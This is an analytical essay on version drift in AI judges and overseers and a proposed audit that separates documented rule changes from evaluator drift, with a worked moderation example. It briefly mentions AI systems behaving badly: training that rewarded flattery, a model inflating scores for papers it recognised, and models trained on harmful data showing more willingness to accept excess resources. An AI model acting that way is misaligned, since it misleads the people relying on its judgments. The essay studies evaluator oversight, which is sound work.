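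Neither the works nor the standard for a fabricated citation had changed. If the judge had been uniformly too harsh, comparisons between models might still have been valid. But if it had checked one model's citations in a good week and another's in a bad week, the second model would have looked more dishonest because of when its citations were checked. Naboulsi noticed the problem during data collection and tested whether it had affected some experimental conditions more than others, which matters more for the conclusions than the average size of the error.

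An exam board would probably think to check a marker who had worked for three weeks. It is easier to forget that a program may need the same check, especially if its version number hasn't changed. A snapshot of the model would have helped little here, because it doesn't include the websites the model could reach that week.

### Moved origin, changed order and lost resolution

Developers often replace an AI judge with its successor and change nothing else. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested how this affects scores. They had an older and a newer version of each of three openly available models, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral, score the same 348 research proposals with the same scoring guide. The proposals were based on machine-learning conference submissions, which human reviewers had already assessed for soundness and flaws. Zhang and Yang registered their main tests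 before they saw the relevant scores.

They describe a judge with a formula:

*s*(*x*) = *g*(*w* · *z*(*x*) + *b*)

Here *z*(*x*) is the judge's assessment of proposal *x* on criteria such as soundness and novelty, and *w* is the weight on each criterion. The offset *b* raises or lowers every proposal by the same amount, and *g* converts the result into the final score *s*(*x*).

Suppose Ann's proposal gets 8 for soundness and 4 for novelty, and Ben's gets 5 and 8. The old judge gives soundness 70 percent of the weight, so Ann scores 6.8 and Ben 5.9. If the new judge adds half a point to every score, they get 7.3 and 6.4, and Ann is still ahead. If it gives soundness only 40 percent of the weight, Ann gets 5.6 and Ben 6.8, which puts Ben ahead. If *g* becomes nearly flat, both may get a 6 whatever their merits.

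| Change | What moves | What it looks like | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved origin | The offset *b* | The average changes but the order stays | Convert the scores, using items that both versions have judged |
| Changed order | The weights *w* | Items trade places | Rescore everything with the new judge, or keep the old one |
| Lost resolution | The curve *g* | Most items get the same score | Don't use the new judge |

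Converting old scores to new ones can't correct for a change in how proposals are ranked, because two proposals with the same old score may deserve different new ones. It also can't recover differences between proposals once the scores no longer show them.

The next table gives the main results, with changes in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread. The anchors are a reference set of 48 proposals, including 12 sound and 12 flawed ones, and the pool is a larger set of ordinary proposals.

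| Versions | Change on anchors | Change on pool | Gap between sound and flawed anchors | Share of top 30% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 SD more lenient | 0.33 SD more lenient | 1.88 to 3.17 | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 SD stricter | 0.11 SD stricter | 1.00 to 3.92 | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 SD more lenient | 0.45 SD more lenient | 0.73 to 0.24 | 59% |

Qwen is a clear counterexample to the assumption, common among people who build these systems, that newer judges are stricter. Zhang and Yang class its change as mainly a moved origin, which is a little generous. A conversion fitted on 40 or more pool proposals removed roughly three-quarters of Qwen's average shift but explained less than 8 percent of the differences between individual proposals. Qwen's two versions also agreed with each other about the pool's order less than either agreed with itself,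 which is a sign of changed order by Zhang and Yang's own rule.

Gemma shows most clearly why comparing averages is not enough. Its average score on the pool barely moved between versions, and the small change could be chance. But the new version was 0.80 SD stricter than the old one on the proposals human reviewers had rated lowest, and 0.43 SD more lenient on those they had rated highest.

The new Mistral gave 93 percent of the pool the same score, even though it still processed what the proposals said. It wrote a different, specific justification for each one, and when it only had to list defects, it found more in the flawed anchors than in the sound ones. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning restored some of the spread in scores, and the collapse didn't occur on a separate set of code-review tasks. A developer could therefore read a dozen of this judge's sensible explanations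 without suspecting that its scores barely distinguished the proposals.

Zhang and Yang would expect most of the 59 percent turnover in Mistral's top group from running one version twice, because the old version was already inconsistent. They found that changing the version added 14 percentage points to the expected turnover for Mistral, 12 for Qwen and 35 for Gemma.

To test whether the newer versions judged differently because they knew more, the researchers gave both versions of Qwen and Gemma identical packets of facts about each proposal. The gap hardly closed, and packets of irrelevant facts had at least as much effect as the relevant ones. This is evidence against the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the packets covered only about 5 percent of the flaws that human reviewers had identified, and facts chosen by an expert might have had more effect.

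Zhang and Yang propose that developers check a new judge on a few dozen anchors, which takes about 200 model calls, before using it for anything important. The check tests for lost resolution first, then changed order, then a moved origin. They set its thresholds after seeing some of their results, but then applied them unchanged to two new pairs of models. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 SD stricter than GPT-5.4 on the anchors, and the check indicated conversion. On the full pool GPT-5.5 was 0.73 SD stricter, and the two versions put a third of the proposals on opposite sides of the cut-off. Conversion reduced that share to 19 percent.

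### The same conference papers under two versions of Claude and Gemini

*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) reports the largest shifts. Twenty AI models reviewed papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a big machine-learning conference, before the conference had decided which to accept. They used the official review form, on which 1 and 2 mean rejection and 3 and 4 mean acceptance.

Claude Opus 4.6 gave 62 percent of 183 randomly drawn papers an accepting score of 3 or 4, while Claude Opus 5.5, released seven months later, gave 10 percent such a score. Ninety-five papers went from acceptance to rejection, and none went the other way. The share fell by 53 percentage points between Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Hydrogen on 60 papers, and again no paper moved up.

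Random variation between runs can't explain this. When Guo re-ran the same versions on a smaller sample of up to 24 papers, the verdict changed for between one and five papers. On that sample, the change of version changed the verdict for 15 papers in the Claude comparison and 17 in the Gemini comparison.

Replacing the vague standard with an explicit target widened the gap between the models. The original prompt told them that most submissions fail and that they should neither inflate nor deflate their scores, which left room for interpretation and could have explained the gap. Guo's new prompt said that about 30 percent of papers get in and that roughly the top 30 percent should receive a 3 or a 4. Opus 5.5 stayed at 12 percent, while Opus 4.6 went up to 92 percent. A model that sees one paper at a time can't easily tell whether it belongs in the top 30 percent, so the new instruction may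 have been less precise in practice than it looked.

The shifts are so large partly because the models hardly used the scale. They gave a 2 or a 3 in 473 of 475 reviews, so a modest change in severity could turn an acceptance into a rejection. The Opus and Gemini models also changed in different ways. Guo asked each model where a paper ranked among all submissions, from 0 to 100. Opus 4.6 accepted papers it ranked above about 42, while Opus 5.5 had a cut-off of about 52 and also ranked papers lower. The two Gemini models had nearly the same cut-off, but the newer one gave the typical paper a much lower rank, 56.5 instead of 75.

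Newer models weren't always harsher. OpenAI's models accepted only 0 to 29 percent of papers in every generation, and in five of the eleven steps between consecutive generations the share accepted changed by no more than 12 percentage points. But shifts in severity seem to be common in other kinds of grading too. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) used methods from exam research and had every AI judge mark every essay repeatedly, which took more than 110,000 model calls. Guo reports that it found a shift in severity in all five of its comparisons between versions.

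### Critique, scorer and verdict

A reviewer has to find a paper's strengths and weaknesses and then weigh them to reach an overall judgment. Guo tried to find out which of these two steps had changed. He removed every score and recommendation from the reviews that two versions had written, leaving only the critiques. Each version then rated its own critiques and the other version's, without seeing the papers. This divides the gap between the two versions into three terms.

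The critique term is the change in the accept share when the newer version's critique replaces the older one's and the scorer stays the same, averaged over the two scorers. The scorer term is the change when the newer version replaces the older one as scorer and the critique stays the same, averaged over the two critiques. The verdict term covers the rest, which is the difference between how a version rated the paper in its full review and how it later rated its own critique.

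The verdict term is the change, from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5, in the gap between a model's acceptance rate in its full reviews and its acceptance rate when given only its own critiques. On 79 papers, Opus 4.6 accepted 65 percent in its full reviews but only 28 percent from its critiques alone, so its full reviews were 37 points more lenient than its own assessment of the critiques supported. For Opus 5.5 the figures were 14 and 7 percent, a gap of 7 points. The verdict term is therefore −30 points.

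| Versions and number of papers | What the scorer saw | Total gap | Critique | Scorer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and 5.5, 79 | Critique only | −51 | −35 | +14 | −30 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash and 4 Hydrogen, 24 | Critique only | −71 | −51 | +1 | −21 |
| GPT-6 Sol and 6.1 Sol, 24 | Critique only | −25 | −4 | 0 | −21 |
| Opus 4.6 and 5.5, 22 | Critique and paper | −68 | −36 | −14 | −18 |
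| GPT-6 Sol and 6.1 Sol, 24 | Critique and paper | −25 | −21 | −12 | +9 |

The total gaps differ from the 52 and 53 points above because Guo did this experiment on other papers.

For Claude and Gemini, much of the shift was already in the critiques. When GPT-6.1 Sol, a model from another company, did the scoring, Claude's critique term was the same −35 points, so that result doesn't depend on the two Claude versions judging themselves. Tone explains some of the term, which shrank to −24 when another model rewrote the critiques in neutral language and kept every technical point. The rest presumably reflects what the critiques said. After the rewrite, Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper and Opus 4.6 listed 12.

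The scorer term is much less stable. Opus 5.5 was the more lenient scorer when it was given only a critique, but the harsher one when it was also given the paper. For the GPT models, even the verdict term changed sign. With critiques alone, both GPT versions rejected nearly everything, which left little room for a critique effect to appear. The three terms add up to the total gap because Guo defined them that way, but their sizes depend on what the scorer is given. They are best read as results of a particular experiment, not as fixed traits of the models.

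The split still helps developers decide what to inspect. If a newer judge writes different critiques, someone can check whether the new complaints are true. If it writes the same critiques but rejects more papers, there may be nothing factual to check, and the developer has to decide how much each weakness should matter.

### Did the newer judges get better?

None of these shifts required changing the written standard. Whether they were improvements varies by model.

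The new Mistral is a worse scorer on almost any reasonable view, because it gives nearly every proposal the same score and so can't help anyone choose between them. Gemma probably improved. It gave lower scores to the proposals that human reviewers thought weak and higher scores to the ones they thought strong, and the gap between its scores for sound and flawed anchors nearly quadrupled. An auditor who treated the old Gemma as the standard would have counted many of these corrections as errors.

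Claude's case is harder to judge. GPT-6.1 Sol checked the weaknesses listed in reviews of 30 papers and found that the text supported 83 percent of Opus 5.5's complaints and 87 percent of Opus 4.6's. Opus 5.5 made more than twice as many complaints, so it probably found more real problems, assuming that one AI model is a fair check on another. But every paper has flaws, and a reviewer who finds 27 of them hasn't shown that the paper should be rejected. Seven of 12 papers that had won major conference awards also got a 1 or a 2 from Opus 5.5, excluding papers it recognized.

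Human reviewers gave a 3 or a 4 in about 24 percent of all initial reviews for the conference, compared with 10 percent for Opus 5.5 and 62 percent for Opus 4.6, so the old version seems to have been far too lenient and the new one somewhat too strict. The two versions agreed fairly well about which papers were better. On 57 papers where their accept shares differed by 44 points, their rankings had a correlation of 0.73, lower than the 0.87 and 0.94 between two runs of the same version. The upgrade would therefore affect a conference that used the models only to rank papers much less than one that rejected everything below a 3.

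Human reviewers agree only weakly with each other, so their level of agreement is an easy standard to meet. Across more than 36,000 submissions, one reviewer's rating correlated at only 0.20 with the average of the other two. On 99 papers, Opus 5.5's rankings matched two human reviewers better than a third human's did (correlations of 0.44 and 0.23), though the uncertainty range just includes no difference.

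Guo has preregistered tests against the conference's decisions, which are due on 16 December 2026. The tests will show whether the models' rankings predict acceptance as well as one human reviewer's first score does, and whether Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 predict it equally well. Guo chose undecided papers because the models may remember old ones. Given only the titles of 60 papers from the previous year, Opus 5.5 recognized 28 and named the right first author every time it gave a name. Opus 4.6 claimed in its reviews to recognize 11 decided papers and accepted all of them, when it would normally have accepted about five. Three of the 11 had been rejected and one withdrawn.

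A newer model may have seen the published decision on an item that its predecessor had to judge without it, much as a human marker may recognize an old exam essay. This is harder to prevent with models than with human markers. Zhang and Yang found that the new Qwen recognized 29 percent of their proposals, compared with 12 percent for the old one. Any replay of stored items meant to separate a change of rule from a change of evaluator has to account for this if the items have become public.

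Even a clear result in December would leave part of the question open. Conference committees make mistakes, and a model could predict their decisions by having the same biases. We also can't learn from the decisions why Opus became stricter. Anthropic may have trained it to catch real errors, or the training may have rewarded criticism for its own sake, much as OpenAI's training accidentally rewarded praise. Either could have produced the 52-point drop, but only the first would be a response to evidence about what makes a good review.

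## An audit in which documented rule changes must explain every verdict shift

The two Claude versions used the same review form, so the shift in their verdicts had to come from the models. An AI developer may well replace its overseer and revise its rulebook in the same month, and either change could then explain a different verdict. An audit could separate the two by comparing the new overseer's verdicts with those of an earlier snapshot and requiring a documented rule change for every shift. Nobody appears to have run the whole audit, but researchers have tried several of its parts.

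### The steps

1. Before an update, the developer stores a sample of items, a snapshot of the overseer, and a dated copy of the rulebook, including unpublished guidance and the system prompt.
2. After the update, an auditor replays the items four times, giving them to the old and the new overseer under the old and the new rules.
3. The auditor repeats these runs without changing anything, to measure re-run noise, and subtracts it.
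4. The auditor tries to match each remaining verdict shift to a rule change that someone with authority recorded before the new overseer began to apply it.
5. People who had no part in the update examine the shifts that match nothing.

The developer should save the snapshot together with the overseer's settings and any web pages the overseer read. It should keep all of these private so that newer models aren't trained on them.

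### 1,000 posts, two overseers and two rulebooks

Suppose a social network replaces its AI overseer in the same week that it loosens its rule on health claims and tightens its rule on paid endorsements. An auditor replays 1,000 stored posts and counts the removals:

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Old overseer | 300 | 240 |
| New overseer | 260 | 180 |

Removals fell by 120, from 300 to 180. The new rules reduced the old overseer's removals by 60 and the new overseer's by 80, an average of 70. Replacing the overseer reduced removals by 40 under the old rules and by 60 under the new ones, an average of 50. The two averages add up to the full drop of 120.

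The new rules changed the number of removals by 80 with the new overseer and by 60 with the old one. Statisticians call this gap of 20 an interaction. Perhaps the new overseer applies an exception that the old one mostly missed. Averaging divides the interaction equally between the rules and the overseer, but that is only a convention. An auditor who skipped the run with the new overseer under the old rules would attribute 60 removals to each cause. Skipping the run with the old overseer under the new rules would instead attribute 80 to the rules and 40 to the overseer, which a developer accused of drift would prefer. Publishing all four totals avoids a dispute over which split to report.

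The totals don't show which posts changed. In this example, 190 posts got a different verdict. Of these, 155 went from "remove" to "keep" and 35 from "keep" to "remove", so the total fell by 120. Someone who saw only the totals would conclude that the network had become more lenient and wouldn't learn about the 35 authors who lost a post. If 95 posts had moved in each direction, the total would have been 300 both times, even though 190 people got a different verdict.

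The auditor checks how the old overseer judged each of the 190 posts under the new rules, and finds that it gave the new verdict on 110. For those posts, the new rules were enough to change the verdict without a new overseer, so a documented rule change is a plausible explanation.

That leaves 80 verdict shifts. In repeat runs, each overseer changes its verdict on about 3 percent of the posts. Two overseers that judged exactly alike would therefore still differ on about 30 posts out of 1,000, so about 50 of the shifts remain unexplained.

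This number is a count of posts, and it equals the overseer's average effect only by coincidence. That average effect, the earlier 50, is a difference between totals, in which shifts in opposite directions cancel out.

After subtracting the noise, the auditor still doesn't know which 30 of the 80 posts to ignore. To find out, she could have both overseers judge all 80 posts ten more times. If the old overseer removes a post every time and the new one keeps it every time, the shift is real. If both give mixed verdicts, the post was borderline all along. This should work fairly well, because AI judges' inconsistent verdicts tend to be concentrated in a small share of items. The 110 apparent matches need the same test, since the old overseer may have reached some of the new verdicts by chance.

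### Parts that researchers have tried

The closest trial is by Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, who gave AI judges records of what AI agents had done and asked whether each agent had behaved safely under a written policy. They then rewrote the policy and left the records alone. To allow for re-run noise, which they call jitter, they ran the identical prompt three times and subtracted:

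excess flips = share of verdicts that change under the rewritten policy − share that change when the same prompt runs again

Some rewrites changed only a policy's wording. Three people had to certify that each of these matched the original in six respects, including scope, exceptions and burden of proof. Other rewrites replaced a strict policy with a lenient one that covered the same risks.

Switching from a strict policy to a lenient one changed between 32 and 71 percent of verdicts in four small commercial models, almost always from unsafe to safe, so the judges were clearly responding to the policy. Rewording the policy without changing its meaning changed up to 9.1 percent more verdicts than noise would. In three of the four models, moving an exception to a different place in the text had the largest effect. In GPT-5.6 Sol, a much larger model, rewording changed no more verdicts than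 noise would.

Weng and colleagues conclude that judges respond to meaningful and meaningless edits "with comparable strength", but their own figures don't support that. Switching to a lenient policy changed several times as many verdicts as the worst rewording did. Still, the 9 percent of verdicts changed by that rewording is a serious problem for the audit. On 1,000 posts, a developer could trace about 90 changed verdicts to a dated edit that hadn't changed what the rules meant. The auditor therefore needs a control run in which the old overseer applies a reworded copy of the old rules. If rewording alone changed 40 verdicts, the 110 matches would be much weaker evidence that changes in the rules' meaning explained the shifts.

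Weng and colleagues changed the rules but kept the same judge, while the comparisons of successive Claude, Gemini and Qwen models changed the judge and kept the same rules. No trial seems to have varied both yet.

Stored snapshots can also help to date an unexplained shift. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) saved copies of chat models every few hundred training steps and asked the copies 550 questions about topics such as immigration and abortion. An AI classifier labeled each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral. When the researchers trained one Llama model on real conversations with an OpenAI chatbot, its probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, coming close to its peak after only 9 percent of the training steps. An auditor could likewise run the 50 unexplained posts through intermediate copies of the overseer to find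 when its verdicts changed, then look at what the developer was training it on just before.

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes a similar check for scoring guides whose meaning shifts during training while their text stays the same. The check would apply each criterion to a fixed set of reference answers at successive stages of training. It has not yet been tested empirically.

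A replay can miss drift if the auditor uses only one setting. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained copies of a small Qwen model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. He then asked the copies questions such as whether they would accept more resources than a task needed. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, a copy trained on three-quarters harmful advice gave the acceptable answer 21 percentage points less often than a copy trained only on correct advice. With 256 tokens of reasoning, a few sentences, the gap fell to 5 points, so most of the drift no longer showed in the answers.

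Part of the reduction is a ceiling effect, because reasoning pushed every copy towards the top of the scale and left less room for differences. Kaplan also studied a model's answers about itself, and nobody has shown that an overseer's verdicts behave the same way. Still, running the replay with reasoning on and off takes little effort. If a developer later shortens the reasoning to save money, drift the audit missed could appear in the verdicts even though neither the model nor the rulebook has changed.

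Kaplan also insists on stating how large a drift a test could have missed. He sets the smallest detectable drift at 2.8 standard errors, which a test would catch 80 percent of the time. In the example, 30 random flips give the net shift a standard error of about 5.5 posts (the square root of 30), so the auditor could reliably detect a net shift of roughly 15 posts in 1,000. She would need 4,000 posts to detect a shift half as large as a share of the posts. An auditor who reports "no unexplained change" without such a figure may have looked at too few items.

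### Can a vague rule explain everything?

If the new rulebook contains the sentence "remove content that harms wellbeing", a developer can cite it to explain almost any removal. The audit would then find no unexplained verdict shifts, however far the overseer's judgment had drifted.

Before the replay, the auditor can have several people read the old and new rules, but not the verdicts, and predict which stored posts should get a different verdict and in which direction. A verdict shift counts as explained only if they predicted it. When the readers can't agree on what a new rule requires, that rule doesn't count as an explanation, and the shifts that the developer attributed to it go to the reviewers.

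Many current policies would produce a lot of such shifts. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested AI models on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, using a policy they had divided into 177 rules. When the models disagreed about a post, they usually cited different rules. For instance, one labeled a crude insult about Christ as intolerance, while another called it merely rude. Two of the researchers judged which model had made the better decision in each disagreement, but they agreed poorly with each other, scoring 0.27 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If people who have spent months with a policy can't tell which reading is better, they also can't tell whether a change from one reading to the other is an error.

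The developer can reduce the number of unexplained shifts by writing clearer rules. Majumdar and colleagues found that adding detailed enforcement rules to short definitions roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged and brought the models' decisions closer to those of human annotators. The audit therefore gives developers a reason to be specific, whereas US agencies have the opposite incentive under the change-in-position doctrine.

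Asking the overseer which rule it relied on would be easier, but its answer may be misleading. In the same study, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 each left about half of the 177 rules uncited, and 40 percent were cited by neither model. The models may have ignored those rules, or the rules may not have applied to any of the posts. A model can also cite a rule that had no influence on its verdict. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes a system in which AI models argue about a case and must base their arguments on clauses they retrieve from the policy. A reader can then check whether a cited clause exists and fits the case. To find out whether the clause affected the verdict, the auditor has to remove it from the rulebook and run the overseer again.

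### Rules written to fit the drift

Suppose the developer notices during testing that its new overseer is lenient toward supplement advertisements, and adds a rule permitting them a week before the overseer goes into service. The rule predates every official verdict, and the old overseer will probably follow it in the replay, so the audit counts the shift as explained. American courts refuse to consider reasons that an agency supplies after its decision, but a similar ban would not catch this case, because the developer added the rule before the official verdicts.

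The auditor can keep some test items secret, which makes it harder to write a rule afterwards that explains all the shifted verdicts. A rule written to cover a known list of awkward verdicts is likely to fit those verdicts better than similar ones its author hasn't seen. The auditor can also ask the developer for its test records, which would show whether the rule came after the first signs of leniency.

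A well-written rule that accurately describes the drift will still pass the audit. This is less bad than it sounds, because a named person has now decided that supplement advertisements may stay up, which nobody had done before. If the drift was an improvement, the developer should adopt it openly. The log should record that the developer wrote the rule after seeing the new verdicts, so that later readers don't assume the rule caused the shift.

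### A documented rule from a corrupt source

A bribed executive can add a rule to the log as easily as an honest executive can. If the overseer applies the bribed executive's rule faithfully, the old overseer will reach the same verdicts when given that rule. The auditor will then correctly report that the overseer follows the rulebook, but the audit will not have protected users from the corrupt rule.

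The objection is right that a clean audit doesn't prove the new verdicts are legitimate. The audit can only show that they didn't arise from drift. But it also gives an investigator a name, a date and a list of the posts whose verdicts depended on the rule. If most of the restored posts in the example advertised one manufacturer's supplement, that would be hard to overlook on a list of 110 posts but almost impossible to see in a total. The outside reviewers should therefore also get a sample of the shifts that the rules do explain.

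### A snapshot that is wrong

If the old overseer was worse than the new one, as the older Gemma model probably was, many of the unexplained shifts would be corrections. Agreement between the versions is also weak evidence that their verdicts are right. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that AI models that evaluate each other can become consistent with one another while moving away from human judgment.

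Updating the standard along with the overseer doesn't solve this either, as an experiment by Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *RECURSE*, suggests. They trained an AI judge by having a copy of the same model check its reasoning and reward it. A checker that they updated together with the judge worked better than a frozen one. But late in training the updated checker's scores became less faithful to human-verified ones, even while the judge was still getting better at hard items in a familiar style. To decide when to stop, the researchers kept 100 prompts with human-verified answers and calculated:

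*V* = (*A* + 2(1 − *e*)) / 3

*A* is the judge's accuracy and *e* is the checker's average error as a share of its scale. The error counts double because training compares pairs of scores, and both scores can be wrong. If accuracy rises from 80 to 84 percent while the checker's error doubles from 10 to 20 percent, *V* falls from 0.87 to 0.81, and the developer should go back to the earlier version.

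An audit needs a similar set of items with verdicts that people have checked carefully. When the current overseer and the earlier snapshot disagree, those items help show which is usually right. The snapshot should be used to detect that something changed, and an auditor who restored its verdict after every unexplained shift would undo improvements.

### A snapshot that ignores the new rules

The replay also works only if the old overseer can apply rules it has never seen. *CourtGuard* gives the example of a safety model that learned in training to reject every critical medical question. A health company then decides to allow general wellness explanations and refuse only diagnoses and prescriptions. The old model may keep flagging harmless wellness advice even though the new rules allow it. The auditor would then see unexplained shifts in the verdicts on those posts and wrongly blame the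 new overseer, which had applied the new rules correctly.

Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 AI judges for this problem. They divide judging into two steps, first identifying a request's subject and severity, then applying the policy to that description. When a policy departed from what the judges had learned in training, for example by declaring a normally forbidden subject safe, most kept to their old boundary. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, reversed individual scoring criteria for medical answers, so that a pass should have become a fail. The verdict reversed in only 16.8 percent of cases in one set of answers and 32.2 percent in another. Their judge was a small, older-generation model, and another small model had written the reversed criteria, so a modern overseer would probably do better.

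These results look inconsistent with Weng and colleagues' finding that 32 to 71 percent of verdicts changed when they loosened their policy. The likely explanation is that the lenient policy covered the same risks and only raised the threshold for a violation, which doesn't require a judge to call something safe that it had learned to call dangerous. If so, a snapshot may be able to follow a modest revision but not a radical one.

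Auditors can check this first with a few dozen easy posts on which the new rule plainly reverses the old verdict. If the old overseer gets most of them wrong, people should apply both rulebooks to a smaller sample instead. The check also shows when the old and new overseers both ignore a new rule, which the replay would miss because no verdict shifts.

General models may make better snapshots than specialized ones. Majumdar and colleagues gave Bluesky's policy to Llama Guard, a model built to apply its own fixed list of harms. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which is high only if a model catches most of the bad posts and flags few good ones. On randomly chosen posts, the policy raised Llama Guard's score from 0.14 to 0.24, while the general model underlying Llama Guard scored 0.44. Developers are also building judges that receive their rules when they are used. *AdaGuard* (2026)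 describes one that accepts any list of policies and learns when it needs to reason about them, though its developers have so far tested it only on artificial policies.

Another solution is to keep the rules outside the model. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CaseLaw*, built such a system at the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu. One fixed model extracts the main claims and risky phrases from a post, and another turns them into numbers so that the system can find the 16 most similar cases in a library of about 40,000. Each of these that is similar enough counts as one vote for its current label. When the policy changes, moderators relabel cases in the library without changing the models.

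The researchers tested this with 50,000 posts about conflict between men and women, a sensitive subject on the site. A policy revision changed the correct label for 10,000 of them while the posts stayed the same. The system's average precision and recall, which F1 combines, were about 84 percent before the revision and 83 percent after it. A conventionally trained classifier fell from about 77 to 65 percent. A rival system that also had an editable library fell from about 79 to 66 percent, perhaps because a trained model still made its final decisions.

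This would make the audit much easier. With the models frozen, any verdict shift must come from an edit to the library, and the auditor can see which relabeled cases decided the verdict. But the evidence comes from one subject on one company's site, and the design mostly moves the risk of drift to the labeling. Thousands of new labels aren't a written rule. If a moderator relabeled cases while her own standards were slipping, the library would record that drift as dated edits. Lu and colleagues store a rationale with each case, and an auditor would want each rationale to name the rule behind the new label.

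### Verdicts that should change without a new rule

The most serious objection is that good evaluators often change their verdicts without any rule change. They learn a fact, notice a flaw in an argument, or come to understand what their own standard requires. An audit that accepted only rule changes as explanations would class all these shifts as drift.

Verdict shifts caused by new facts are easy to check. Alloula and colleagues wrote 194 requests that used slang or mentioned events from after July 2024, which the AI judges were unlikely to know. A short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the judges' F1 score by an average of 0.06, about 10 percent, and irrelevant explanations had little effect. The auditor can use the same method. If a regulator has recalled a supplement since the old overseer's training ended, the auditor adds the recall notice to the post and runs the old overseer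 again. If the old overseer then agrees with the new one, the recall explains the shift. The developer should therefore keep a dated log of new evidence next to its log of rule changes.

Better reasoning is harder to test this way. If the new overseer has found a gap in a proof, the auditor could show its argument to the old one, but a mistaken argument might be just as persuasive, so someone competent has to check the proof.

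People often discover their standards only while they are grading. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed this in nine software developers testing a tool that builds automatic checks from a person's grades. The developers graded lists of names that an AI model had extracted from tweets. Five wanted to add criteria after they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two developers, for example, began by rejecting any list with an entry that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing the model's output, they wanted to require only that most entries be proper nouns.

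The researchers call this criteria drift. It happens because people need criteria to grade outputs but must grade outputs to work out their criteria. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would end it, because the criteria depended on the particular outputs people saw. They compare this to courts, where new cases keep unsettling the standard.

One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output that didn't seem bad, just to stay consistent with earlier grades. A strict audit would reward an AI overseer or a human grader for doing the same, because the verdicts would match the written rule even though the evaluator was hiding what it had learned.

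But a grader who feels that her understanding has deepened may be wrong. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) examines how much criteria drift is real and how much is a reaction to the particular outputs people saw. Some themes became rarer in people's criteria after they saw examples, possibly because the examples narrowed their attention. AI models also relied on the outputs they were shown when writing criteria. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who assessed chatbot answers grew more familiar with the criteria over two rounds without necessarily becoming more accurate. Many came to trust answers that listed more references, whether or not the references were good.

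Two later projects deal with turning a single case into a general rule. *ValiAssist* (2026) reports that programming instructors hesitated to apply a new criterion to a whole class because they couldn't tell whether it would work beyond the example that had prompted it. Its tool shows them which conditions each piece of feedback met. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) adds that criteria from individual cases have to combine into scoring rules that cover every input, including unexpected ones.

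A workable audit could borrow from both. When a grader or overseer arrives at a new criterion, someone writes it down as a proposal. Other people then test it on the stored items, including those the grader has already judged. If it holds up, the developer adopts it as a documented rule change and regrades the earlier items. Until then, any verdict that depends on the proposal goes to the reviewers, who may approve it. This weakens the requirement, since a verdict shift now needs either an earlier rule change or the approval of a named person who had no part in the shift.

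The audit's workload depends on how many shifts need a reviewer. One person could examine the 50 unexplained posts in the example in perhaps a day. If the same share of posts were unexplained on a site that judges a million a day, reviewers would have 50,000 to examine daily. They could read only a sample, and they should probably group similar shifts before choosing it, because fifty removals with one cause need a different response from fifty unrelated ones.
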